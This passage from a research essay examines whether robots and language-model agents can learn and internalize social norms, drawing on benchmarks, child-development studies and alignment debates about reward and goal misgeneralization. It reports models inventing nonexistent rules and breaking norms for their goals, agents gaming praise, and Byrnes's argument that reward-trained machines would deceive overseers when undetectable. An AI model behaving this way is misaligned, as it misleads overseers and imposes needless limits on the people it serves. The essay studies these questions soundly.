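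Most of the human participants reported that they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and being sanctioned themselves. How a robot learns norms matters in a care home, because a robot that learns mostly from its own breaches has to disturb residents before it learns which behavior to avoid.

### Telling a norm from a habit

People in a group also share habits that nobody enforces, so a newcomer that copies everything will pick up those habits along with the norms. Li and colleagues tested this with eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly. They gave all the other agents a habit unrelated to the norm, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded in every episode for six of the norms. It did worse with the two that forbade a particular door, and in one of these it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queuing and right of way.

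Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found much more copying. They had a language model, the newcomer, answer difficult questions with help from two others, which replied "No response." unless its message followed a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". A newcomer that only kept a record of earlier discussions rarely found the norm, even when it used a much stronger model. Adding a separate component for working out norms helped considerably. But when the others also had harmless habits, such as using the made-up word "velmish", the newcomer copied those too. The versions that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits, and they kept copying them even when the researchers penalized it.

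According to Wynn and colleagues, children also imitate unnecessary actions, but they do it because they infer that the actions are norms, and they do it less often when they see another explanation. The NormGym result looks better for the models partly because Li and colleagues chose norms that GPT-5.6 Sol already followed perfectly. A model that is easily confused by habits would have been less likely to follow those norms perfectly.

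The models' guesses in NormGym also included many rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% were invented and another 29% only repeated its instructions. In one case, it correctly described how the queue should bend, then added that agents should leave by a certain route and keep out of several areas. An invented rule lowers the score only if it stops the newcomer from reaching a goal or makes it break a real one. In a house, a robot that invents such rules could stay out of the hall forever because it once saw everyone avoid a wet floor there.

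### Training a model to find norms

Li and colleagues then tried to improve a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by training it on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17, which all belonged to families of norms the model had practised. The best training combined choosing a move that the norm allowed with judging whether someone else's move broke the norm. Success in the café rose from 0 to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 episodes.

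A version that practised only the second exercise learned to judge 79.9% of moves correctly, up from 53.4%, but it never succeeded in the café. Judging a move in an exercise and finding a norm while pursuing a goal therefore seem to be different skills, at least for a model of this size. Even after training, the models hardly changed their guesses in response to what other agents did. The researchers did not try the same training on a larger model.

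### When researchers find the norms

Researchers can also work out the norms themselves and give them to the program. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, did this with an on-screen game in which one player controls a pedestrian, the other controls a car, and each wants to cross an intersection first. Players lose points for changing speed and earn 50 for crossing first, and both lose heavily if they collide. In 3,456 rounds between 96 people, the researchers compared the pairs who coordinated well with those who did not, and found three differences.

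In the successful rounds, it became clear early on who would go first. One player pressed ahead while the other gave way. And the player who was closer or faster usually went first. The researchers measured the first of these with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here the pᵢ are the probabilities of the three possible outcomes: the pedestrian goes first, the car goes first, or they collide. If all three are equally likely, h is about 1.58. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, h is about 0.57. h fell quickly in good rounds but stayed high until late in rounds that ended in a collision.

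Yang and colleagues wrote these three principles into the instructions for a language model. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small program to copy its decisions, and people played against that. Together, the two players scored nearly four times as much as when the model's instructions only described the game, and 43% more than pairs of people had. But the three principles raised the total score by only 12% over instructions that simply put avoiding collisions ahead of crossing first, so most of the fourfold gain did not require a detailed account of human norms.

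Programs trained to imitate the human players scored lower than the one based on the principles. The program trained on only the best rounds did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, probably because it never learned to recover when coordination started to fail. A robot that only watches a well-behaved household might have the same problem.

In this study, people found the norms and the program applied them. The program inferred nothing from its partners' reactions, which could only be changes in speed.

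### Following a norm and finding one

GPT-5.6 Sol's success in the café more than doubled, from 44.0% to 90.7%, when the researchers told it the norm. The model and the kind of test were the same, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. NormAct reports a similar gap, but its models most likely knew the norms and did not apply them until someone brought them up. A robot could fail in either way in the same kitchen, by overlooking an ordinary norm about other people's mugs or by never discovering that this family keeps one shelf for guests.

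In both cases, the simplest remedy is to tell the robot the rule, as one would tell a babysitter. This helps a lot, but the models in NormAct still broke the norm in more than a third of trials after being told the rule. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models as simulated household robots and likewise found that they tended to do worse when they had to fulfil a request within household rules. People also rarely state their norms, as Malle and colleagues noted.

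NormGym and NormAct are simulations, and neither has a caregiver or anyone else who teaches the newcomer, explains a correction or forms a relationship with it. No one in NormGym minds a breach, because the other agents are route-planning programs and the simulator adds the red cross automatically. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that research on norms among language models has to make the agents' expectations observable as well as their behaviour. The café's agents have no such expectations, although these are part of what Malle and colleagues mean by a norm.

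Both tests therefore measure whether a model can identify a norm and comply with it, not whether it is committed to the norm. A model that learns to use only the left door knows a rule, but the rule is arbitrary, since the researchers could have taught it to use only the right door. People also follow arbitrary norms, and may do so out of respect for those who expect it. But because a newcomer in NormGym never gains by breaking the norm, one that followed it out of respect would act just like one that followed it only for points. The newcomer also has no way to object when another agent uses the wrong door, so the test can't show whether it would enforce the norm on others, as people who have internalized a norm often do.

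## How to tell whether a norm has been internalized

A child who leaves a biscuit alone while a parent watches may, like a newcomer in NormGym, be following the norm only to avoid a sanction. Developmental psychologists have therefore looked for situations in which a child who has internalized a norm behaves differently from one who only obeys.

### Alone with the forbidden toys

Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, followed 108 children in Iowa, observing them in a laboratory at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. One room had a shelf of very attractive toys within the child's reach. The mother told the child not to touch them, and enforced this while the two played, had a snack and opened a gift. In another room, she asked the child to pick up many toys from the floor.

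The researchers distinguished two kinds of obedience. In committed compliance, the child seems to adopt the mother's wishes as its own. Children who complied this way looked at the shelf without reaching for it, turned away without being told, or said something like "no-no toys". When they tidied up, they went from one pile to the next without a reminder, and some beamed or clapped. In situational compliance, the child cooperates only while the mother keeps up the pressure. It stops touching the toys when she steps in, but soon hovers around the shelf again.

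Committed compliance was much more common with the prohibition than with tidying up. Children showed it in 40% of the half-minute periods in which they paid attention to the forbidden toys at 14 months, and in 85% at 45 months. For tidying up, the figure rose only from 14% to 29%.

To see how the children behaved unsupervised, the researchers had each mother repeat the prohibition, give her child a dull sorting task and go into the next room for eight minutes. After the first minute, a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three of the toys and left. The researchers scored how long the child obeyed, how much it played with the toys and how much it only looked at them. They call a high score internalization, but the score measures behaviour, so a child could get a high one without caring about the rule.

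Children who had shown more committed compliance with the prohibition also left the toys alone more when their mothers were out of the room. From 22 months on, the correlation at each age was between 0.34 and 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The relation remained after Kochanska and her colleagues adjusted for two other possible explanations. Children of forceful mothers might comply less willingly and also misbehave more when alone, and a child who found the toys boring would do well in both situations. Children who had shown more situational compliance with the prohibition did worse when alone.

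Willing compliance predicted how children behaved on their own only for the same kind of demand. Willing compliance with the prohibition did not predict whether they would go on tidying up by themselves, and willing tidying did not predict whether they would leave the toys alone. When left alone, a robot might therefore obey a prohibition but still neglect its duties.

Fear is another possible explanation. Children who were more afraid of masks and odd objects tended to show more committed compliance with the prohibition, though not with the chore. The analysis of children's behavior when alone did not adjust for fearfulness, so some of them may have avoided the toys because they were timid. That would resemble Leonardo's learned avoidance more than respect for a rule.

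Committed compliance also seems to matter over longer periods. Kochanska and Aksan found in *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience* that it predicted internalization from toddlerhood to preschool age, while situational compliance did not. In *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization*, Kochanska tested one explanation, that committed compliance affects how children see themselves morally, which then guides what they do. Her data on 74 children at 56 months supported this only for boys' compliance with prohibitions.

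### Correcting a puppet

A child who follows a rule when alone may do so out of habit or fear, but it is less obvious why either would lead the child to correct someone else.

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught children simple games with made-up names. In one, called "daxing", the player used a bat to push a block across a board until it fell into a gutter. A puppet named Max then tilted the board so the block slid in. For some children, the experimenter had presented tilting the board as a mistake, and Max said he was going to dax. For others, she had presented pushing and tilting as equally good options, and Max said only that he would show them something. Each child took part in two games presented each way.

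The 24 three-year-olds protested more when Max's action was a mistake than when it was not, often in words that referred to how the game should go, such as "No! It does not go like this!" The 24 two-year-olds' use of such words did not differ significantly between the two cases. But when the researchers also counted simple commands like "Take the stick!", the two-year-olds too intervened more in response to mistakes.

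In a second experiment, another 24 three-year-olds learned a game with coloured blocks. Max said either that he would play the game or that he would rather build, and then built something with the blocks. The children protested much more when he had said he would play. Since the game and the action were the same both times, they could not simply have disliked what Max was doing. They seem to have understood that the rules applied to him only if he was playing.

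A child who says nothing may still have noticed the mistake. Children who rarely corrected Max in the warm-up tasks, where he made practical errors such as forgetting a tool, also protested less in the games. Rakoczy and colleagues suggest that some of these children were shy.

*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so children's protests in these experiments provide only limited evidence of how they come to understand norms. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also examine what the method can establish. Rakoczy and colleagues themselves mention that games may be a special case, because they are more isolated from the rest of social life than property is, and a three-year-old who objects when Max plays a game wrongly might not object when he takes Casey's mug.

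### If the teacher allowed it

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that children aged about two and a half to six call an act wrong because they expect someone to punish it. If so, their moral judgements would amount to reward-seeking. His student Elliot Turiel disagreed, and from the 1970s he and collaborators such as Judith Smetana tested Kohlberg's idea by asking children about acts that an authority permits.

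The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how researchers told children about an act, such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school. They asked whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher or the rules allowed it, and whether it would be wrong at another school. By their fourth birthday, most children said that acts such as hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them, usually because they hurt someone, but that wearing pyjamas would be acceptable with the teacher's permission. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, more than 100 studies in this tradition have found that preschoolers have some capacity for genuine moral judgement.

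A recent attempt to reproduce the result with young children failed. Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, showed 30 four-year-olds short videos and had them rate how nice or bad each act was. After all the ratings, the researchers asked whether each act the child had called bad would be okay if the teacher said so. The children said no in 70% of cases for acts such as hitting and 64% for acts such as wearing pyjamas to school, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 30 children, the researchers could have missed a modest difference, but the classic studies suggest it should be large. The children rated the harmful acts as worse, so they distinguished the two kinds by seriousness. They may just have been reluctant to take back a judgement, or have thought that a teacher ought not to allow bad behaviour of any kind.

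The answers also depend on who made the rule. In *Children's understanding of social rules and social status*, Nobes and Pawson questioned 129 children aged four to nine. The children thought conventions invented by adults were harder to change than those invented by other children.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when someone calls an act wrong even with permission. Turiel linked such answers to harm, injustice and the violation of rights. Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it, and found that they treated this much like hitting, even if the hosts had said it was fine. He concluded that strong feelings such as disgust can produce the same pattern as harm. When other researchers repeated the experiment, 71% of participants thought the spitting had a bad effect on the other guests, which would fit Turiel's view. But in two studies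 by Berniūnas and colleagues, people gave the "moral" pattern of answers for many acts they had called harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how well Turiel's definition applies across cultures is still an open question.

The answers are judgements, which may not match behaviour. A child who knows that hitting is wrong may still hit someone ten minutes later. The method is even less informative about a language model, because psychologists have published the questions and the usual answers for decades, and the model may have learned both from its training text.

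### Six tests for a robot

The studies of children suggest tests we could give a robot. Suppose the norm is that nobody takes Casey's mug without asking. We can compare a reward-seeker, a rule-follower like Baxter, and an agent that values the norm because it cares about what Casey is entitled to.

1. The tutor leaves. If a reward-seeker has learned that people scold it only when they are in the room, it takes the mug. The rule-follower and the valuing agent leave it alone. A designer could fake a pass by giving the robot no way to detect people, so that it has the same information in an empty room as in a full one. The tester should therefore check first that the robot can tell the difference, for example by teaching it to greet whoever is there.

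2. Reward stops or reverses. When praise for leaving the mug alone stops, a reward-seeker may gradually lose the habit, and if taking the mug starts to earn points, it will take it. The other two turn down the points. These points must not come from Casey, because praise from Casey for taking the mug would be good evidence that Casey no longer minds, and then even the valuing agent might take it. A designer could fake a pass by switching off the robot's learning.

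3. The situation is new. A reward-seeker extends what it learned to situations that produce similar inputs, so it might leave every red mug alone because Casey's is red. The rule-follower goes by the conditions in its rule and also leaves Casey's new blue mug. The valuing agent can handle cases that the rule doesn't mention. A rule against picking up Casey's things would not stop a robot from reading a diary that Casey left open on the table, but concern for Casey would. A designer who knows the test case in advance can train the robot on it, so the tester should choose it after the training has ended.

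4. Compliance costs the robot its own goal. Suppose the robot needs the mug for a chore worth g points, and a scolding worth −5 follows with probability p. Ignoring delays, a reward-seeker takes the mug if g is greater than 5p. If people notice one theft in ten, it takes the mug for anything over 0.5 points, and if they notice nine in ten, for anything over 4.5. A rule-follower with a fixed prohibition never takes it. A valuing agent might take it in an emergency, for example to put out a small fire, but its decision would not depend on the chance of getting caught. The tester should therefore vary the size of the gain and the chance of discovery separately. The easiest way to fake a pass is to give the robot a goal that hardly matters to it.

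5. Someone else breaks the norm. If Dana pockets Casey's mug, a reward-seeker does nothing unless objecting has earned it rewards before. A rule-follower objects only if its rules cover other people's actions and also require it to speak up. The valuing agent has a reason to say something or to tell Casey, although it might hold back for other reasons, as shy children did with Max. A designer could script an objection to every breach. As a control, Casey could take the mug, in which case the robot should say nothing. But a script that checks who owns the mug would pass the control too.

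6. The authority withdraws the rule. Here the tester needs a convention and a norm that protects someone. Suppose the head of the household tells the robot that it no longer has to use the back door, and that it may now read Casey's letters. A reward-seeker drops both norms once it stops expecting punishment, and a simple rule-follower deletes whatever it is told to delete. The valuing agent starts using the front door but leaves the letters alone until Casey agrees. A designer could fake this by marking certain rules as permanent.

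Sometimes no single person has the authority to withdraw a norm. Malle and colleagues observe that when a community's norms change, people sometimes keep demanding compliance even as fewer of them comply. A robot that dropped a norm because one person told it to might then offend everyone else.

A robot that only follows rules could pass all six tests if its rules were detailed enough. They could include rules about who may waive other rules and when to speak up. Malle and colleagues propose that an agent should resolve conflicts between norms by comparing how strongly the community demands each one. A rule-follower built this way could break a minor prohibition in an emergency without considering whether anyone would notice, just as an agent that values the norms would. The tests are therefore better at ruling out that a robot values a norm than at confirming it.

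### How the robots do

No researcher has given any of these robots the whole set of tests, but experiments with the robots and the way they work provide some of the results. In the table, "impossible" means that the program or the experiment lacks something the test requires.

| Test | iCub (Deechee) | Social-referencing robots | Reward-trained learners | Ownership robot (Baxter) | Language-model agents |
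| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tutor leaves | Impossible | Not tested | Failed (Cobot) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reward stops or reverses | Impossible | Not tested | Passed when it stopped (Nexi), failed when it favoured the wrong action (virtual dogs) | Not tested | Not tested |
| The situation is new | Impossible | Not tested | Not tested | Passed | Passed in about half of trials (NormGym) |
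| Compliance costs the robot its goal | Impossible | Not tested | Impossible | Impossible | Failed in many trials (NormAct) |
| Someone else breaks the norm | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible (NormGym) |
| The authority withdraws the rule | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Not tested |

Deechee could not take any of the tests, because nothing it learned affected what it reached for.

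Cobot failed the first test when it returned to a more even mixture of actions after User M left the room. This was sensible, since Cobot had learned M's tastes and had no reason to start roll calls for people who didn't enjoy them. But if a robot had learned not to read M's letters, starting to read them once M left would be a serious fault.

The reward-maximizing virtual dogs failed the second test even though nobody had tried to bribe them. Their tutors had unknowingly let them earn more reward by turning back than by finishing.

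Baxter passed the test of a new situation when it refused to pick up a block that no one had mentioned, because it had classified the block as owned. It could not take the test of withdrawn authority, because its rules do not record who made them. If someone told Baxter that it could now throw away Xuan's things, it would have no basis for questioning that person's right to allow it.

Leonardo, by contrast, would go on avoiding Casey's mug even after Casey said it could use it, because its program can't connect permission with the feeling it stored. It would also keep following a harmless convention, or avoiding a toy that someone had frowned at by mistake. By Turiel's criterion, all of these look like moral convictions, because no authority can overrule them. A similar doubt applies to people, since a strong feeling might explain why Nichols's dinner guests still object after the hosts have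 given permission.

The language models had mixed results on the fourth test. In NormAct, they often broke a norm to reach their goal, even when the researchers had told them the rule, but they always followed the rule about other people's belongings once they had been given it. The children in Kochanska's laboratory had also just heard the rule, because their mothers repeated the prohibition just before leaving. It is unclear how the models or the children would behave a week later without a reminder.

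The researchers could easily test what language models do when the penalty disappears. In the earlier NormGym example, the newcomer would then lose 1.5 points by walking to a permitted door instead of the nearest one. The researchers would have to tell the model that breaches no longer carry a penalty. They would also have to remove the instruction to work out the group's norm, because otherwise a model that followed the norm might only be following that instruction.

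None of the systems could show whether they would object when someone else broke a norm. In NormGym, the newcomer cannot object because the café allows it only to move or wait. Language models can produce objections, so a version with a "speak" action could include the puppet experiment. The physical robots are limited by their programs, which apply what they learn only to the robots' own behaviour.

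### Persistence and inertia

Nexi's pass on the second test is very little evidence that it had internalized the norm. The tutor had switched off Nexi's learning, so Nexi could not have unlearned the norm after people left.

The remedy is to leave the robot's learning on and check that it works. During the period when nobody praises the robot for leaving the mug alone, the tutor could teach it a new chore. If it learns the chore and still leaves the mug alone, its program hasn't simply stopped changing.

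But some programs, such as COACH, learn normally and still keep their current behavior when they get no feedback. The COACH robot in the earlier example, which had learned to ask before taking a mug about 71% of the time, would keep asking at that rate through years of silence. A single reward of +1 for grabbing a mug without asking would lower the rate to about 54%. The norm lasted only because the robot had not been rewarded for breaking it, so a test of persistence should include some of that reward.

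People also persist for reasons that have little to do with values. Ho and colleagues describe a toddler, Maria, who struggles to open a box. Her mother encourages her and then has to leave, and Maria keeps trying until the box opens. In their explanation, Maria learned from the encouragement that she was on the right track. She may not care about perseverance at all; she wants the box open and has learned how to open it. Likewise, a robot that treats praise as information about what its tutor wants could keep leaving the mug alone because it has had no evidence that the tutor wants anything else.

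Returning to a norm after breaking it might be better evidence of internalization than persistence, because inertia does not explain the return. For example, a robot that had started to lift Casey's mug could put it down before anyone reacted. Kochanska and her colleagues recorded when children began to touch a toy and then stopped on their own. Such self-correction was not associated with the other signs of internalization at any age. One possible reason is that children who never reach for the toys have nothing to correct, so a lack of self-correction is not evidence against internalization in a child or a robot.

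### Having something to give up

Kochanska and her colleagues chose toys that children would want to play with and counted how often each child turned its attention to the toy shelf. If a child has no interest in the toys, leaving them alone isn't evidence that the child has internalized a norm.

Most of the robots give up nothing comparable when they follow a norm. Baxter followed the rule over Brawer's command when it refused to throw away Xuan's block, but it lost nothing by refusing, because it had no use for an empty table. Reward-trained learners have no goal apart from the reward. If Nexi stays two feet away because it predicts approval, it isn't holding back a wish to come closer. Such a robot might conceivably value a norm, as a person who doesn't like wine might sincerely value sobriety, but nobody could find this out by watching it follow the norm.

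Deechee was the only robot here with a preference for a forbidden object, but it could not obey. Baxter, which could obey, had no such preference.

A robot with both could take a proper test. The tester would first measure how much the robot wants the mug when no norm applies, for example by how far it will travel or how many points it will give up to get it. Suppose it will give up up to 8 points. After people have taught it the norm, the tester leaves it alone with the mug, with no reward or punishment. If it doesn't take the mug, the norm outweighs a goal worth at least 8 points to the robot, as long as it still wants the mug. The tester can check this by having Casey give permission. A robot that then goes straight to the mug has been holding back, while one that ignores it may have lost interest or learned to dislike the mug, as Leonardo would.

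The designer could still decide the result in advance. If the program gives every learned prohibition a weight of 100 and every goal a weight of 10, the robot will leave the mug, and the test will only have confirmed those two numbers. The test would be more informative if the norm's weight depended on the robot's experience. A robot from a household that cared about Casey's property would then give up more to leave the mug alone than an identical robot from a household that didn't, and the difference would come from the people who taught them.

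## Could trained approval become a value?

If two identical robots grew up in different households and only one learned to give up something it wanted for the sake of Casey's property, the difference would come from their upbringing. Researchers disagree about whether what that robot learned would be a value. Alex Turner argues that reward can leave a learner with goals of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes think upbringing works on children only because of traits children already have. Others hold that a machine must have something to lose before anything can matter to it. If Malle and colleagues are right about what norm competence requires, a household robot might not need values.

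### What reward leaves behind

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and that what a reinforcement learner ends up pursuing depends on which actions were rewarded and in which situations. On this account, the learner usually does not want reward itself.

In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. When the button is pressed, the robot's network is probably processing the trash, the can and its own arm, so each press strengthens those computations. Later the robot might discover what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it would press the button, because nobody has ever rewarded it for thinking about the button. Pressing it repeatedly would train the robot to press buttons instead of putting trash away, so a clever robot that wants the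 trash put away would avoid pressing it.

REINFORCE, one of the methods Turner has in mind, uses COACH's update rule with the return G in place of the tutor's feedback. G sets the size and direction of each change to the robot's behaviour, but when the robot later chooses an action, it calculates each action's probability from the state alone. A TAMER robot instead chooses by comparing predictions of its tutor's approval. Turner's argument therefore fits COACH better than TAMER, although a tutor could say the same "good" and "bad" to both.

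Turner argues that even if training keeps whatever earns the most reward, it favours learners that want something that reliably comes with reward as much as learners that want reward itself. For example, if a robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one, a robot that wants red things does as well as one that wants reward. He also points out that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures that mainly care about passing on genes.

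The choice of learning method is a harder problem for Turner's argument. Some programs keep a table of expected returns for every state and update it until a large reward anywhere raises the estimates for all the states that lead to it. Such a program does end up pursuing the reward. Turner remarks that if people learned this way, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force them to go and take it. He argues that real agents can't explore that thoroughly, since one that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. But a small world is easy to explore, and the virtual dogs that maximized reward did learn to walk in loops for praise.

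In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust behaviour directly without building a model of the world to plan with. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that the essay's claim fails even for these methods because of meta-learning, in which a trained network picks up its own learning procedure. A robot trained in hundreds of households with different rules might learn to try things out in each new house and do more of whatever people there approve of. It would then be seeking approval, since approval is what the households have in common.

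Turner partly anticipates this. He accepts that training on many tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking, but notes that it also favours learners that simply do the rewarded activities. That reply is weaker when the rewarded activities change from house to house, because a robot that kept doing what the last family liked would do badly with the next one.

Turner's claim is testable because he defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. A tester could let a robot choose between pressing its own reward button and putting the trash away unrewarded. If capable robots with many kinds of training history kept choosing the button, Turner would be wrong. Human preferences already provide some evidence against his claim. Turner guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than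 the pizza without the pleasure, although he doubts that pleasure is the same as the brain's reward signal.

### The coin and the end of the level

Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) found that agents could learn a different goal from the one their trainers rewarded. In the experiment that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts, an agent in a video game was rewarded for collecting a coin and for nothing else. During training, collecting the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level. When the two no longer coincided, the agent's behavior showed that it had learned to go to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a learner keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal its trainers did not intend.

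A small calculation shows how the same thing could happen with Casey's mug. The robot has one weight for things that belong to Casey and another for red things. Its probability of leaving an object alone is 1/(1 + e^−w), where w is the sum of the weights that apply to the object. Both weights start at 0, so it leaves Casey's red mug alone half the time. Under COACH's rule with α = 1, one "good" for leaving the mug raises both weights to 0.5, and a second raises them to about 0.77. The robot now leaves the mug alone 82% of the time. It would leave Casey's blue mug alone 68% of the time, and a red cup that belongs to nobody just as often, because the praise raised the weights for ownership and colour equally.

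*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training is vulnerable to this when the situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and lies away from the end in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end misses that coin and averages 0.999, while an agent that always fetches the coin averages 1. Training that maximizes the average only slightly favors the second agent. If the coin later lies away from the end in every level, the first agent earns nothing.

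The paper's remedy is to make the agent's worst regret as small as possible, where

regret = best possible return − the agent's return

The agent that runs to the end has regret 1 in the odd level and 0 in all the others, so the training concentrates on the one level that barely affects the average. The paper proves that this approach is robust to goal misgeneralization. A tutor could do something similar by seeking out Casey's blue mug and the ownerless red cup. Baxter's tutor supplied such a case by letting the robot pick up an object with no owner. But tutors would have to find these cases themselves, and they can't test for a confusion they haven't thought of.

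*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict what an agent will pursue in new surroundings from its training history. The researchers train agents to pursue one goal object, or two different ones in sequence, then give them a choice of two objects and count how often they choose each. The sequence matters for household robots too. If a robot moved from Casey's family to another, the second family's approval might replace what the robot had learned from the first, or only hide it until the robot met something unfamiliar.

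The coin experiment partly supports Turner, because it shows that the agent had not simply learned to seek reward. The agent went to a place where there was no longer any reward to collect. But the experiment also shows that a lasting goal can differ from the intended one. A robot trained with approval could become firmly attached to tidiness, or to Casey's smile, and still have no regard for Casey's property.

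Even the word "goal" may be too strong. If the end of every level lay in the same direction, a habit of running that way would produce the same result. And if the agent could not learn during the test, its persistence is no better evidence than Nexi's.

### Levers and machinery

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, takes his title from a story about a science-fiction show. A captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids and takes a lever from its bridge back to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality the lever would do nothing without the machinery it controlled. Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake when they propose to give an AI kind but occasionally strict parents and expect it to grow up kind.

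He illustrates the mistake with an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. An onlooker sees the coat appear after the cold and credits the cold. But growing a coat only when it is cold takes more genetic machinery than always growing one, because the animal also needs a way to sense cold and to grow fur in response. Likewise, a child that becomes kind when people treat it kindly needs more machinery than one that would be kind regardless.

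Children do more than copy what they are exposed to. Those who grow up hearing a pidgin, a simplified mix of languages, come to speak a full language with its own grammar. Yudkowsky illustrates how much the learner has to contribute by pointing out that a fish can't be raised as a Mormon.

This directly challenges Turing, who hoped that a child's brain had little mechanism and a lot of blank paper. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* applies the same challenge to current systems and rejects the idea that humans or AIs start as interchangeable blank slates.

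Deechee, for example, reacted when tutors pushed its arm, but holding a cube out of its reach had no effect on it.

Yudkowsky thinks a machine could have the machinery in principle, but considers it easier to program kindness directly than to program a kindness that depends on upbringing. Turner might answer that reward can build machinery as well as operate it. He believes that people learn to care about dogs through reinforcement learning, so he counts human values as evidence for his view. The coin experiment supports Turner up to a point, since nobody had programmed the agent to head for the end of the level. It also supports Yudkowsky, because the agent received the reward without learning what the trainers meant by it.

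### A reward for imagined approval

Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, proposes what the inborn machinery might be. He agrees with Turner that the brain learns by reinforcement, but thinks human rewards include one that most artificial learners lack, which he calls "Approval Reward". We feel good when someone we are dealing with is paying attention to us and seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased. This reward then spreads to situations where the other person is absent and we only imagine their reaction. Byrnes thinks it explains why people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching, and why they are ready to punish those who don't.

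Byrnes contrasts this with a person who secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following the rules. He predicts that the robot would acquire something like a "desire to be noticed following the rules", rather than come to think that following them is good, and that it would deceive people when deception worked better.

The difference can be put in terms of the earlier example, where a reward-seeker took Casey's mug if its gain g was greater than 5p, with p the chance of a scolding worth −5. Suppose a second robot also receives −c whenever it imagines Casey's disapproval. It takes the mug only if

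g > 5p + c

When nobody can find out, p is 0. The first robot then takes the mug for any gain, while the second, with c = 2, takes it only if the gain is more than 2. To give a robot this penalty, its makers would have to base its reward on what it is thinking as well as what it does. Byrnes holds that the human reward function works this way, and that nobody yet knows how to build a machine's reward function to do the same.

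Leonardo has a small part of what is needed, since a person's frown can put it in a negative state. But its program links that state to an object, such as a toy. For approval in Byrnes's sense, the robot would have to recognize that the frown was about itself.

The penalty c could also be fragile. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published in July 2026, Byrnes argues both sides of whether people are honest only because they might get caught. On the pessimistic side, he notes that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. A machine far more capable than the people around it might know that they could never catch it lying, and then it would not imagine being found out.

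Arguing the optimistic side, Byrnes replies that he dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet is hardly bothered by open disagreements that he knows will annoy people. This suggests to him that he is protecting his pride in being honest, and not just his reputation. He concludes that such motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only in certain kinds of learner. One man's introspection is weak evidence for this, and he seems to recognize that when he calls for more scrutiny of his ideas.

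Byrnes also doubts that approval from a particular person would teach a machine the right thing. If a man called Hugh does the approving, not all the actions he approves of will be honest, but all of them will end with him looking pleased. Byrnes expects the machine to learn to come across well to Hugh, because "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty. This is another example of goal misgeneralization, in which the machine learns to pursue Hugh's pleased expression just as the earlier agent learned to pursue the end of the level.

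Byrnes puts more hope in a second route, which starts from something the learner already likes. A man who loves the taste of wine tends to admire people who know about wine, and then take pride in knowing about it himself. A machine built to dislike confusion might similarly come to take pride in getting things right and telling others. Byrnes admits the plan sounds convoluted, and he has not tested it.

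Psychologists dispute whether people are born with mechanisms specialized for norms. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a "norm system", a set of mechanisms dedicated to learning, following and enforcing the rules around us. Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that cultural evolution explains the evidence better than inherited mechanisms specialized for rules do. If she is right, much of what Yudkowsky attributes to genes might come from other people, and a machine might get it from them too.

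However, Byrnes's Approval Reward only makes other people's good opinion pleasant. The rules can come from whatever those people approve of, so the proposal does not depend on a mechanism for rules. Heyes's argument would count against the proposal only if infants also had to learn to enjoy approval.

Language models often act as if approval mattered to them, although no one built in a social drive. Byrnes says they do this because they imitate humans, who do have the drive. He takes no position on whether the resemblance will last as the models become more powerful. He is much less hopeful about agents that get their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) argues that a superintelligence of this kind would be ruthless.

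The view that upbringing needs inborn social machinery would be hard to defend if robots without it were raised with ordinary praise and scolding, kept learning, and still left the forbidden mug alone when they wanted it and knew nobody would find out. One such robot could be an accident of training, but if most robots raised this way did the same, the inborn machinery would look unnecessary.

### Something to lose

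When a child goes hungry, the hunger matters to the child whether or not anyone else cares. Deechee's −1 for the heart cube was an entry in a table, and if the researchers had changed it to +1, Deechee would have been neither better nor worse off. Some people conclude that a robot cannot value anything, including Casey's property, until things can go well or badly for the robot itself.

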